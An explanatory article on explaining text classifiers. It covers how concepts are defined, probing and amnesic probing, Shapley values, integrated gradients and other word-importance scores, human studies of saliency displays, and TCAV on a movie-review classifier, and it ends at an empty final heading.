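# Explaining text classifiers with human concepts defined by groups of words

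## Concepts, words and the inside of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that scores a piece of writing for each of several categories. Websites use classifiers to flag abusive comments, and firms use them to sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Most are now neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from labelled examples. No programmer writes the rule by which such a network marks a comment as abusive, so anyone who relies on the result has to find out some other way what the score depends on.

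One common kind of explanation gives each word in a text an importance score. Concept-based explanations use larger units. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) describes them as methods that measure how far high-level ideas, which a text may convey explicitly or implicitly, influence a model's predictions. Examples of such ideas are negative sentiment, family and sarcasm. The network receives a string of words in which these ideas are not separate items, so somebody has to decide which strings of words stand for sarcasm before anyone can measure its influence.

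### From a sentence to a score

*Towards Procedural Fairness* (Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues, 2022) gives a pair of comments that can illustrate how a classifier works. A toxicity classifier gave "I saw these people. They are terrible." a 0.56 probability of being toxic. When "wonderful" replaced "terrible", the probability was 0.01, the same as for "I saw these people." alone. The classifier's makers took RoBERTa, a network that had learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and trained it further on public comments.

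The classifier first cuts the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a marker token at the front to stand for the whole comment. Each token has its own row in a large table. The row is a list of numbers called the token's embedding (768 numbers in base-sized RoBERTa and its predecessor BERT). At this stage, "bank" has the same embedding whether the sentence is about money or a river.

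The layers of the network change that. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer of a transformer, the design that BERT, RoBERTa and today's chatbots share, as two additions (leaving out a rescaling step):

h′ = h_old + Attention(h_old)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h_old is the set of lists that the layer receives, one per token. Attention moves information between positions, so the list for "terrible" can include information from "people". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then reworks each position's list separately. Base-sized BERT does this twelve times. A layer's activations are the lists it outputs, and they depend on context. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) grouped words by their activations and found that decimal numbers in percentages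 fell into a different group from those in sums of money, though the digits looked much the same.

The classifier uses only the final activation of the marker token to score a text. A last block of arithmetic turns that list of numbers into one raw score per category (toxicity, insult, threat and so on), and a squashing function turns each raw score into a probability. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) write f^[ℓ](x) for the activation of layer ℓ on input x, and f_k(x) for the score of class k. The network can be split at any layer into a lower part that maps a text to an activation and an upper part that maps the activation to a score. Methods that represent a concept inside the network work with the activation at this split.

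They also need to describe the upper part, usually with the gradient. Suppose a layer held only two numbers. Raising the first by 0.1 while holding the second still lifts the class score by 0.05, a slope of 0.5. Raising only the second by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.02, a slope of −0.2. The gradient is the list of these slopes, (0.5, −0.2). To find the slope in another direction, we multiply the gradient and that direction entry by entry and add the products. For the direction (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.14, so a step of length 0.1 should lift the score by about 0.014. A real layer has hundreds of slopes per token, and software computes them all in a single backward pass. TCAV, a widely used concept method, uses the sign of this sum for a direction that represents a concept.

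Yeh and colleagues describe gradient explanations as a limiting case of changing the input and watching the output, with the change shrunk to almost nothing. Replacing "terrible" with "wonderful" is a much larger change, and most points between the two embeddings correspond to no word. The gradient at the original comment therefore may not predict the classifier's score after the word is replaced.

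### One prediction or many

The word "terrible" raised one comment's toxicity score from 0.01 to 0.56, but that doesn't show that negative sentiment raises toxicity scores in general. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) calls an explanation local if it concerns a feature's effect on the prediction for a specific example, and global if it concerns the feature's general effect on the classifier. A person whose comment a website has removed wants a local explanation, while an auditor deciding whether the website should run the classifier at all wants a global one.

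*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) uses "global" for explanations of an entire model, one class, or a set of examples. A global claim is therefore incomplete unless the examples it covers are specified, since a classifier could respond to negative sentiment in comments about people and ignore it in comments about computers.

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of explanation methods for language models, describes computing a concept's global effect from local ones by estimating its effect on each text in a dataset and averaging the results with certain adjustments. Opposite effects can cancel out in the average. If a concept raises the score by 0.3 in half the texts and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, the average effect is zero, although every prediction depends on the concept. TCAV instead counts the share of texts in which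 the score rises, but this ignores the size of the change, so a rise of 0.0001 counts as much as a rise of 0.3.

### Encoding and use

Much research on the inside of language models relies on probes, which are small, separate classifiers that take the activations of the network under study as input. To look for sentiment, a researcher collects activations for positive and negative sentences and trains the probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about sentiment, and researchers usually say that the network "encodes" sentiment.

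Even if a probe can detect a property in a network, the network's output may not depend on it. Barez and colleagues say a probe can support the conclusion "P is encoded" but not "the model uses P". The probe may have picked up something that accompanies the property, as word frequency does part of speech, or later layers may not use the information. A probe with enough capacity can also score well by exploiting noise, so careful studies train a second probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites 2021 work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes reached high accuracy on properties that the model did not need for its task.

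Someone who looks only at a model's middle layers may credit it with an ability that its answers lack. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave small open language models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families 10,000 prompts about how often a letter occurs in a word, with the answers 1, 2 and 3 equally common. Accuracy stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models overwhelmingly answered "1". Yet the early and middle layers encoded information about the letters, and the researchers traced part of the failure to components in the last layers that suppressed the correct answer. These models generate text rather than classify it, and much stronger ones now exist.

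Evidence of use requires an intervention. In amnesic probing, a technique that Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, one takes the direction w that a probe has found and subtracts from each activation h the part that lies along it:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The network then continues from h̃, and the researcher checks whether its output has changed. As a control, the researcher also removes the same number of randomly chosen directions, since any damage might hurt performance. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues concluded that a probe's performance on a property is not correlated with the property's importance to the task. Barez and colleagues explain that the results of removal are also ambiguous. The output may stay the same because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere,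 or may change a lot because the subtraction also removed other concepts.

According to Barez and colleagues, concept-based methods examine internal representations but typically establish correlations, and they support causal claims only when researchers also intervene on what they have found. Methods that use the gradient come closer than a plain probe to showing what the network uses, because the gradient of a class score passes through the upper layers, which produce the classification. However, researchers measure the gradient along a direction derived from examples that somebody chose. If all the negative examples also happen to be about people, the direction represents both properties, and the gradient calculation cannot separate them. The results therefore depend heavily on how researchers define a concept and choose its examples.

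### What counts as a concept

Ghorbani and colleagues concede that a concept is hard to define precisely, and instead list three desirable properties. An example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, and different people should attach similar meanings to it. Examples of one concept should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts, which they call coherency. The concept should also be important, meaning that the class cannot be predicted correctly without it.

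Their own work was on photographs, and they tested the first two properties on about thirty people. Participants found the odd one out of six image pieces 99% of the time when an algorithm had formed the groups, and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. They agreed much less when they had to describe a group in one word. On average, a little over half chose the most frequent word or a synonym of it. People can evidently agree that some things belong together without agreeing on what to call them, which is awkward for concept explanations because the reader mostly sees the name.

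Nejadgholi and colleagues adapted this list to text, defining a concept as a meaningful, human-defined abstraction that is expected to be important for the task and that a coherent set of examples can specify. Changing "necessary" to "expected to be important" is sensible. They point out that negative sentiment is not necessary for toxicity, since "You are so smart for a woman" is an insult built around a positive word. Also, if concepts were important by definition, no test could find one to be unimportant.

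Dalvi and colleagues loosely define a concept as a group of words linked by almost any linguistic relation. The relation can be semantic, such as names of ice-hockey teams, morphological, such as first-person singular verbs, or lexical, such as words that begin with "anti". Their procedure sorted roughly 210,000 word occurrences from news text into 1,000 groups according to BERT's activations. Annotators then judged 279 of the groups and found a meaning in 243. The groups often didn't follow textbook categories. Even parts of speech, the ready-made scheme that matched best, fitted only 30% of the groups. One group, for example, contained "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" as well as "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny".

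The members of such a group are words in context, so one spelling can belong to several groups. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) illustrates this with "trump", which appears in different groups for different facets of the word. This definition has the advantage of staying close to the network's own arrangement of language, but an idea only counts as a concept if it appears as a group of word occurrences.

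Researchers who work on causal effects use "concept" differently again. Feder and colleagues define a concept as a higher-level unit than the word, such as sentiment, formality or topic, and for measurement they treat it as a variable that is present or absent in a text. In the notation of Toker and colleagues, a concept C changes from a value c to another value c′, and a diagram records which concepts influence which others. The variable can be a restaurant's ambiance in a review, as in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023), or the writer's gender, which need not be a topic of the text. Using this definition requires working out how the text would have read if the variable had taken another value. One can then compare the classifier's outputs for the original and rewritten texts without access to its activations, so the approach can be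 used on commercial models that run behind a web service.

Barez and colleagues define a concept most broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. They add that a network may represent units for which people have no word. An explanation meant for people can use only units that have names, so it may miss something the network depends on.

### Stripes and sentences

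Stripes are the standard example of a concept in image research. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes the method, which is to feed the network images with and without the concept and train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Anyone can check the examples at a glance. Researchers can also cut a striped patch out of a photograph, enlarge it and run it through the network by itself, as Ghorbani and colleagues did with their image pieces.

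Photographs can cause problems too. The algorithm of Ghorbani and colleagues rated players' jerseys as more important than the ball for recognising basketball, and 48 of the 50 training images they inspected from that class contained a jersey. But a jersey occupies a region of the picture that one can point to. Nejadgholi and colleagues observe that there is no equally obvious way to define a concept in text, and this is because of how language conveys ideas.

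Many different words can express the same idea. English has hundreds of adjectives for disapproval, and no short list is obviously the right sample. A text can also express an idea without using any particular word for it. "The soup came after an hour and we ate it in our coats" is a bad review with no negative adjectives. Similarly, Feder and colleagues expect that a classifier trained to identify a politician in a news article would probably still succeed if the name were deleted, because the rest of the article indicates who it is. They conclude that a concept corresponds to a whole neighbourhood of meaning.

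Context can also change what the same words mean. In examples from Nejadgholi and colleagues, "They are terrible." is toxic after a sentence about immigrants and harmless after a sentence about computers. A striped patch cut from an image is still striped, but "terrible" on its own no longer shows what it describes. Since activations depend on neighbouring words, the network will also represent the isolated word differently than it would inside a comment.

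### Four ways to define one

In practice researchers define a concept for a text classifier in one of four ways, and negative sentiment can serve to compare them.

The simplest way to define a concept is with a list of words, such as "terrible", "cruel" and "ugly". *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of this idea, in which a finite vocabulary of representative words stands for a concept, as "east" and "west" stand for direction. A list takes little effort to make, and a sceptical reader can go through it in a minute. But it misses whatever people express without the listed words, and it includes words with several senses. A single word is also an odd input for a network that has only classified comments.

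A template deals with the last problem by putting each word into a fixed sentence. Nejadgholi and colleagues used "They are ___." with 100 adjectives for each of five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Because the rest of the sentence stays the same, any difference between two levels has to come from the adjectives. The drawback is that all the evidence concerns one kind of very short sentence.

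Whole texts suit concepts that individual words don't convey, such as veiled hostility or irony. The researcher defines the concept by collecting real posts or comments that express it. These texts also have other features, including their topic, length, spelling and the habits of the website they came from. The texts chosen for contrast should have the same features, which is hard to arrange and harder to verify.

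Labels let people record a concept's value for every text in a dataset, so a single review can be marked negative about one thing and positive about another. This fits the view of a concept as a variable. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) call collections of restaurant, beer and hotel reviews labeled this way invaluable for controlled experiments. They also warn that a fixed set of labels excludes concepts that were not obvious to its creators.

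The method used to define a concept can affect how clearly it stands out in a network's activations. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, built some text concepts from occurrences of related words and others from human labels of meaning, then fitted a simple region around the activations of each. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, both kinds of region captured about 94% of new examples of their concept. In tests with equal numbers of texts with and without the concept, texts with it made up an average of 79% of those inside a word-based region but only 57% of those inside a label-based one, where 50% would mean no separation. Pictures did no better than labels, at 50% to 55%, so a concept that is easy to show to a person is not always easy to isolate in activations. Word-based concepts may separate better partly because they repeat the same few tokens, which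 a network can easily recognise. A concept defined by a word list can therefore separate well even when the list represents the idea poorly.

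## What word importance scores leave out

Word importance scores measure how much each word contributed to a prediction, without using concepts. Displays usually show the scores as colours, here green for words that raised the classifier's score and red for words that lowered it. Suppose a classifier scores film reviews for how favourable they are, and it correctly marks a review containing "not a good movie" as unfavourable. "Not" is deep red and "good" is faint green. These colours may mislead a reader, who could reasonably conclude that "good" counted slightly in the film's favour when the classifier worked quite differently.

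A display like this can mislead in three ways. The scores may be unfaithful, so they don't match what drives the classifier's output. They may be computed correctly but still hide how words affect each other. Even without these problems, a score on "good" doesn't show which idea the word stood for. People can also misread the colours, and several experiments have measured how.

### Three ways to score a word

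The most direct method is to delete a word and see what happens. If f(x) is the classifier's score for text x, and x₋ᵢ is the same text without word i, the deletion score is

dᵢ = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

*AISA* (2026) describes a system that assigns codes to highway construction accident reports. To measure the importance of each word, the system removes the words one at a time and records how far the probability of the predicted code drops. This takes little computation, but it only measures each word's effect when all the others are present. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", deleting either word may barely change the probability because the other is still there, so both words can score near zero.

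Shapley values avoid this by testing each word in many different companies. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the words are the players, and v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in the set S are present. One adds the words one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that word i makes when it enters:

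φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out word i, n is the number of words, and the fraction is the share of word orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The values of all the words add up to the score of the full text minus the score of an empty one. The number of sets doubles with every added word and passes a billion at thirty words, which makes exact calculation impractical for longer texts, so SHAP, the best-known software for computing these values, uses a sample of the sets. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used 2,048 sets plus two for every word, and replaced each missing word with the token for unknown vocabulary.

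Integrated gradients use the slopes of the network instead. The method starts from a baseline x̄, such as a text made only of unknown tokens, and moves in a straight line through the embeddings to the real text x. For each number j in the embeddings, it averages the slope along the way and multiplies the average by the distance covered:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂xⱼ dα

A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding, and the word scores again add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the baseline. Zafar and colleagues approximated the integral with 300 steps. Unlike deletion and Shapley values, the method needs access to the model's gradients. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on financial language, objects that the method also assumes continuous inputs. Text consists of separate words, and turning them into embeddings may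 not preserve the relations among them.

### Where the reversal goes

This example uses invented scores for the phrase "not a good movie". Suppose only "not" and "good" matter, and positive scores mean a favourable review.

| Words present | Classifier's score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| "good" | +2 |
| "not" | −0.5 |
| "not" and "good" | −2 |

Two words can enter in two orders. If "good" enters first, it moves the score from 0 to +2. If it enters after "not", it moves the score from −0.5 to −2, a change of −1.5. The average change is 0.25, shown as faint green in the display. "Not" changes the score by −0.5 when it enters first and by −4 when it enters after "good", so its value is −2.25. The two values add up to −2, the score with both words present, as they should.

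This classifier counts "good" as strong praise when it stands alone and as criticism when "not" is present, but the display shows neither. A second classifier that always adds 0.25 for "good" and subtracts 2.25 for "not" would give the review the same score and produce an identical display. However, deleting "not" would raise the first classifier's score to +2 and the second's only to +0.25, a difference nobody could predict from the colours.

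*InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that this happens because a Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the words involved. The interaction here is the pair's score minus the scores of its two words alone, or −2 − 2 + 0.5 = −3.5. Each word gets half of that, −1.75, which lowers the score of "good" from +2 to 0.25.

The other two methods don't show both effects of "good" either. Deletion gives "good" a score of −1.5, which shows that the word counted against the film in this sentence but omits its +2 effect when "not" is absent. "Not" gets −4, so the two scores add up to −5.5 for a review that the classifier scored at −2. For integrated gradients, suppose the score varies smoothly between the four cases as 2g − 0.5n − 3.5gn, where g and n rise together from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). The slope for "good" then falls from +2 at the start of the path to −1.5 at the end, but the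 method reports only the average, which is 0.25 again and hides the change of sign.

One remedy is to report a feature's effect on its own separately from its effect in context. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) computes both effects and uses them to give the feature one of six labels. By these rules "good" would be "reversed", because its two effects have opposite signs, and "not" would be "amplified". Oh worked with tables of data, such as medical insurance records, not text. On eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of the pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values received different labels. Features with nearly equal scores therefore often play different roles, at least in tables. A drawback of applying the method to text is that the effect of "good" on its own depends on how the classifier scores a review with almost nothing in it.

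Another remedy is to score combinations of words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes explanations that score every pair of tokens, and others that link whole phrases in different parts of the input. A review of 200 words has 19,900 pairs, so a display has to omit most of them. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) adds that the usual pair scores assume both words contribute equally. Such a score assigns the −3.5 to "not" and "good" jointly, although English speakers would say that "not" changed the effect of "good".

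### Whether the scores are faithful

So far the scores have been exact, but in practice different methods often choose different words. Lai, Cai and Tan (2019), in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, applied two methods to BERT and compared the ten words each ranked as most important in a restaurant review. One used the network's attention weights, which govern how much information moves from one token to another. The other, LIME, fits a simple additive formula to the network's outputs on altered versions of the text. The only word on both lists was "enough". The attention list included the full stop, while the LIME list included "fresh" and "favorite". Two methods that measure different things may disagree without either being faulty, but a reader who sees only one list wouldn't know that the other exists.

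Retraining can change the scores too. Zafar and colleagues trained BERT twice on film reviews, changing only the random numbers from which training starts, and compared the top quarter of words according to SHAP. The two networks never had exactly the same top words for a review. When whole sentences were scored instead, the top quarter was identical in 53% of cases. Matches are more likely with sentences partly because a review has fewer sentences than words, but if a review has eight sentences, two random choices of two would match less than 4% of the time. On Wikipedia articles, however, the word scores were more stable than the sentence scores for all four networks tested.

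In a second test, they compared the trained network with a copy whose classification layers they had reset to random numbers. Good explanations should differ between the two networks. The top sentences had no overlap in 49% of cases, while the top words had no overlap in only 8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random pairs out of eight sentences would have no sentence in common about 54% of the time, while two random sets of 50 words out of 200 would almost always share some.

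Stability is only a sign of faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly, with two conditions. The scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or the network in a specified way. The network must also have been trained with such changes. If the change is masking words, for example, the network must have been trained on masked text.

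The example fails the first condition if the change is to delete one word. The positive score for "good" suggests that deleting it would lower the classifier's score for the review, but deleting it raises that score from −2 to −0.5. The Shapley value is mathematically correct but has the wrong sign as a prediction about deletion. Because a score can be faithful to one kind of change and not to another, anyone who calls an explanation faithful should say which kind of change they mean.

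Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) likewise conclude in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* that the size of a score and its direction need separate tests. They compared SHAP with direct interventions on features inside GPT-2 Small, a small language model, on a sentiment task. Scores computed for each example indicated the direction of an effect better than scores averaged over many examples. They also seemed better at ranking the features by importance, but that advantage came from how active the features were. The study tested internal features rather than words, but a colour display also combines size and direction in one signal.

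Computing Shapley values requires the classifier to score fragments such as "not a movie" and texts in which most words are unknown tokens. A network trained only on complete reviews has not learned to score such inputs, so some of the scores averaged into a Shapley value may reflect how the network handles broken text.

### How people read the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people correctly read the importance scores that colours encode. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences each, with words shaded in red, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so they could separate its influence from that of the words. They then used a statistical model of the roughly 7,500 ratings to estimate the influence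 of each property of the shading and words, allowing for differences between participants.

Shading had by far the largest influence on ratings, as it should, but word length also mattered. With the same shading, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. The rise may be due to longer words having a larger coloured area. People also gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative sentiment, apparently mixing what was important to the model with what they would have found important themselves. A reader who thinks "good" ought to matter may therefore overestimate its importance when it is shaded faint green.

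The team repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and again with 60 people and real integrated-gradient scores. Word length had a significant effect in all three studies. Word frequency had an effect only in the last, so there is much less evidence for it. Showing the scores as bar charts instead of shading removed the effect of length.

A follow-up, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), tested how neighbouring words affect people's ratings of a word's importance. It used 100 participants and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants saw random colours and others saw SHAP values. With random colours, a word on the left that formed a common phrase with the rated word, as "New" does with "York", could pull the rating towards its own importance. Unrelated neighbours pushed the rating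 away from theirs. With SHAP values, the influence within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour instead, so it is unsettled which side matters. Word length affected ratings again, but word frequency had no apparent effect with random colours.

A more recent study, *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people find highlighted words useful. Five medical experts each sorted 200 research articles by type of study, with words highlighted according to attention weights. For systematic reviews, they rated the highlights 2.58 out of 5 when shown as background colour and 1.75 when shown as bars under the words. They rated the classifier's bare probability above 4 for every type of article. Five people is a very small sample, and attention weights are a disputed measure of importance. Still, the bars were the least liked here, even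 though people read them more accurately in the earlier experiment.

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared highlighted words with written reasons. The 166 participants looked at product reviews that a system had marked as real or fake. For each review, they saw a version with coloured words and a list of reasons written by a large language model, such as that the reviewer had described the same purchase as a gift for two different children. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), the average rating was 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. The ratings of satisfaction, trust and understandability were almost perfectly correlated, so they probably measure one general impression.

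A more serious problem is that the researchers did not test whether the written reasons matched what drove the classifier, and they had told the language model in the prompt to be convincing. People may therefore have preferred and trusted explanations that had little to do with how the classifier reached its decisions.

### Whole sentences and longer stretches

If single words carry too little context, a display can highlight larger pieces of text, such as sentences. Zafar and colleagues tested sentence highlighting on people as well as on networks. Crowdworkers judged whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether a Wikipedia article was promotional or neutral. They saw the text plain, with words highlighted or with sentences highlighted. Both kinds of highlighting covered about 10% of the text.

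| Share of correct answers | Plain text | Words highlighted | Sentences highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2,150 answers) | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Wikipedia articles (1,950 answers) | 62% | 61% | 65% |

Participants did better with highlighted sentences than with highlighted words on both tasks. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, though the paper describes the improvement as significant. The clearer result is that on film reviews, participants made more mistakes with either kind of highlighting than with plain text. They were trying to find the right answer rather than predict the classifier's, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well they understood the classifier.

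*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) measured simulatability, or how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. It tested three open language models that answer questions about a passage, rather than text classifiers. A stand-in reader, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to another question about the same passage. Telling the reader which sentence was most influential raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while telling it the most influential word changed that share by between −1.1 and +0.6 points.

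It is uncertain whether people would benefit in the same way. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models used as stand-in readers can largely bypass the explanations. The researchers balanced their test so that a stand-in giving the correct label every time would score 0.5 on average. Stand-ins given only the task and the class names scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and adding word scores brought small gains. Hong and Roth avoid part of the problem by subtracting the score their stand-in reached without an explanation.

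Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026), in *What You Read is What You Classify*, highlight pieces of text of varying size. They object that SHAP and LIME highlight scattered tokens that are hard to interpret. Instead, they train a second network to produce a mask, which gives each token a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the token's embedding by that number. Training rewards masks that preserve the correct classification, hide as much of the text as possible, and change little from one token to the next.

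The researchers tested the method on DNA sequences cut into tokens of six letters. The original classifier sorted the sequences into four broad groups with 99.1% accuracy. Accuracy was 98.4% with the mask and 46.7% with the mask inverted, so the mask had kept the parts that mattered. The typical mask left about three continuous stretches visible. However, accuracy fell to 76.4% when the researchers rounded every mask value to 0 or 1, as one might for a clean display, so the partly masked tokens had still contributed. The stretches are also long partly because the training penalises fragments, and the study did not include ordinary text or human readers. On a review, such a mask might well highlight all of "not a good movie", which would keep the negation together with the word it negates.

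### From a word to an idea

Even that highlight would not show whether the classifier responded to negative sentiment, to a common phrase in bad reviews, or to the frankness of people who dislike a film, because all three are consistent with the same coloured words. This gap between words and concepts also appeared in interviews that Naveed and colleagues held with ten people before their main study. Asked how they recognise a fake review, the participants mentioned excessive detail, a promotional tone, contradictions, and whether the writer gave both strengths and weaknesses. None of these is a property of a single word. Sarcasm isn't either, and in a sarcastic review the words that get high scores may mean the opposite of what they normally do.

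The same researchers say that highlighting works well where particular words distinguish the classes, as they often do in sentiment analysis. Word scores also point to places in the text that a reader can check. Their advantage over every concept method is that nobody has to decide in advance what to look for, so they can turn up something no one suspected. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial services that filter hate speech, used SHAP this way. It found that words such as "gay" and "jews" contributed to OpenAI's service flagging harmless sentences as hateful, while positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to its missing hateful ones.

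This evidence is useful to someone who has to fix a filter, and getting it didn't require a list of concepts. But it doesn't show whether the service reacts to any mention of a minority, to these particular words, or to topics in which they often occur. Telling these apart requires many sentences that share one of the ideas and differ in other ways, and someone has to define the idea before collecting them. A Shapley calculation can also score concepts instead of words, but a person or procedure still has to supply the concepts.

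## Positive adjectives in a movie-review classifier

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) lets a user define a concept with examples. It then estimates whether a network's score for a class would rise if an input's activations moved slightly towards those of the examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for images in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, where they asked, for example, how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras.

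A tutorial for Captum, Meta's library for explaining neural networks, applies TCAV to movie reviews, with "positive adjectives" as the concept. The example is small enough to work through by hand, including the parts that go wrong.

### The classifier and its examples

The classifier is a convolutional network, an older and simpler design than BERT, trained on film reviews from IMDB. It reads exactly seven tokens, so the software pads shorter texts and cuts longer ones. Each token becomes an embedding of 50 numbers, and 300 filters slide along the text. Of these, 100 cover three neighbouring tokens at a time, 100 cover four and 100 cover five. At each position, a filter multiplies the embeddings by its weights and adds the products. The network sets negative results to zero, keeps each filter's largest result, and combines these 300 numbers into a single raw score.

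The tutorial applies TCAV to the layer of four-token filters and to the layer of five-token filters. A seven-token text contains four windows of four tokens and three windows of five, so it has 400 activations in the four-token layer and 300 in the five-token layer. Both layers take the same embeddings as input, and neither feeds into the other.

Each concept example is a word or short phrase surrounded by full stops, such as "so good", "even greater" or "grand". Each of the five contrast sets consists of poem fragments, such as "when i peruse the conquered fame of", drawn at random from the same collection.

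### Finding the concept vector

TCAV first runs both sets of examples through the network and records the activations a of one layer. A linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets apart. It gives every activation a weight, adds the weighted activations and a constant b, and assigns a text to the concept if

w · a + b > 0

The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weight vector w is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the concept's side. Scaling w to length 1 gives the concept vector v. Captum trains its default classifier on two thirds of the examples and tests it on the rest. If the sets are equal in size and the test accuracy is near 50%, the classifier has found no usable direction, so there is no point in continuing.

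The position of the adjective matters because Captum joins the activations of all windows into one long list, which gives the concept vector a separate entry for each filter at each window. The network keeps only the strongest window of each filter, so the slope of its score is zero at all the others. For a test sentence, only the concept vector's entries for that sentence's strongest windows count. If "fantastic" always came first in the concept examples, the later windows would contain only full stops and padding, and their entries would contain no information about adjectives. A review with its praise at the end might then get a score that has little to do with the concept.

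Captum therefore varies the position of the main word, to make the concept "more abstract and independent of the location". The positions are unevenly spread, at least in the ten examples the tutorial prints. The main word comes fourth in six of them, second in two and first in two, and never in the last three places.

### From slopes to a score

The next step uses the gradient of the class score at this layer. For a text x, Kim and colleagues calculate

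S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations and h is the part of the network that turns them into the score for the class. S(x) is the directional derivative, the slope of the score in the direction of the concept vector. The TCAV score is the share of texts of the class for which S(x) is positive:

TCAV = (number of texts with S(x) > 0) / (number of texts)

This score ignores the size of the slopes. Captum's documentation, *Concept-based Interpretability*, also describes a magnitude score, which divides the sum of the positive slopes by the sum of the absolute values of all slopes. For three texts with slopes of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, this gives 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The program instead returns the mean of the slopes, about 0.07, so anyone who uses this option should check which quantity they have.

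The tutorial computes TCAV scores for three favourable sentences: "It was a fantastic play !", "A terrific film so far !" and "We loved that show !". It does the same for three unfavourable ones: "It was not a good movie", "I've never watched something as bad" and "It is a terrible movie !". Positive adjectives score high for the favourable sentences and low for the unfavourable ones, in both layers and with all five contrast sets. Meta AI (2021) presented the high scores as a sign that positive adjectives matter for predicting positive sentiment.

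### Repeated runs and the significance test

Any two sets of examples, even random ones, produce a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new random contrast set each time. A meaningful concept should give similar TCAV scores in every run. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect if the concept has no consistent effect. In their zebra experiment, this test removed some vectors for "dotted" that had scored high by chance.

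Later studies often measure the null value instead of assuming it. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) train additional vectors on pairs of random sets and compare their scores with the concept's scores. They use Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, and require a p-value below 0.01.

If a result is significant, the choice of contrast texts probably doesn't explain the effect, but the effect may still be tiny. Suppose the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 30 runs, the t-value against 0.5 is 0.7, far from significant. With 500 runs it is 3.0, clearly significant, although the network and the concept haven't changed. The analyst chooses the number of runs, so the average score matters more than the p-value.

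The best evidence for TCAV in the original work comes from an experiment where Kim and colleagues knew roughly the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the images, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested each network on pictures without captions to see what it relied on. Accuracy stayed high for cabs, so the networks had mostly used the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy depended on the share of wrong captions. The TCAV scores for "image" and "caption" closely followed this pattern. Fifty crowdworkers who instead saw maps of important pixels correctly identified whether the image or the caption mattered more 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

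### Problems with the film-review example

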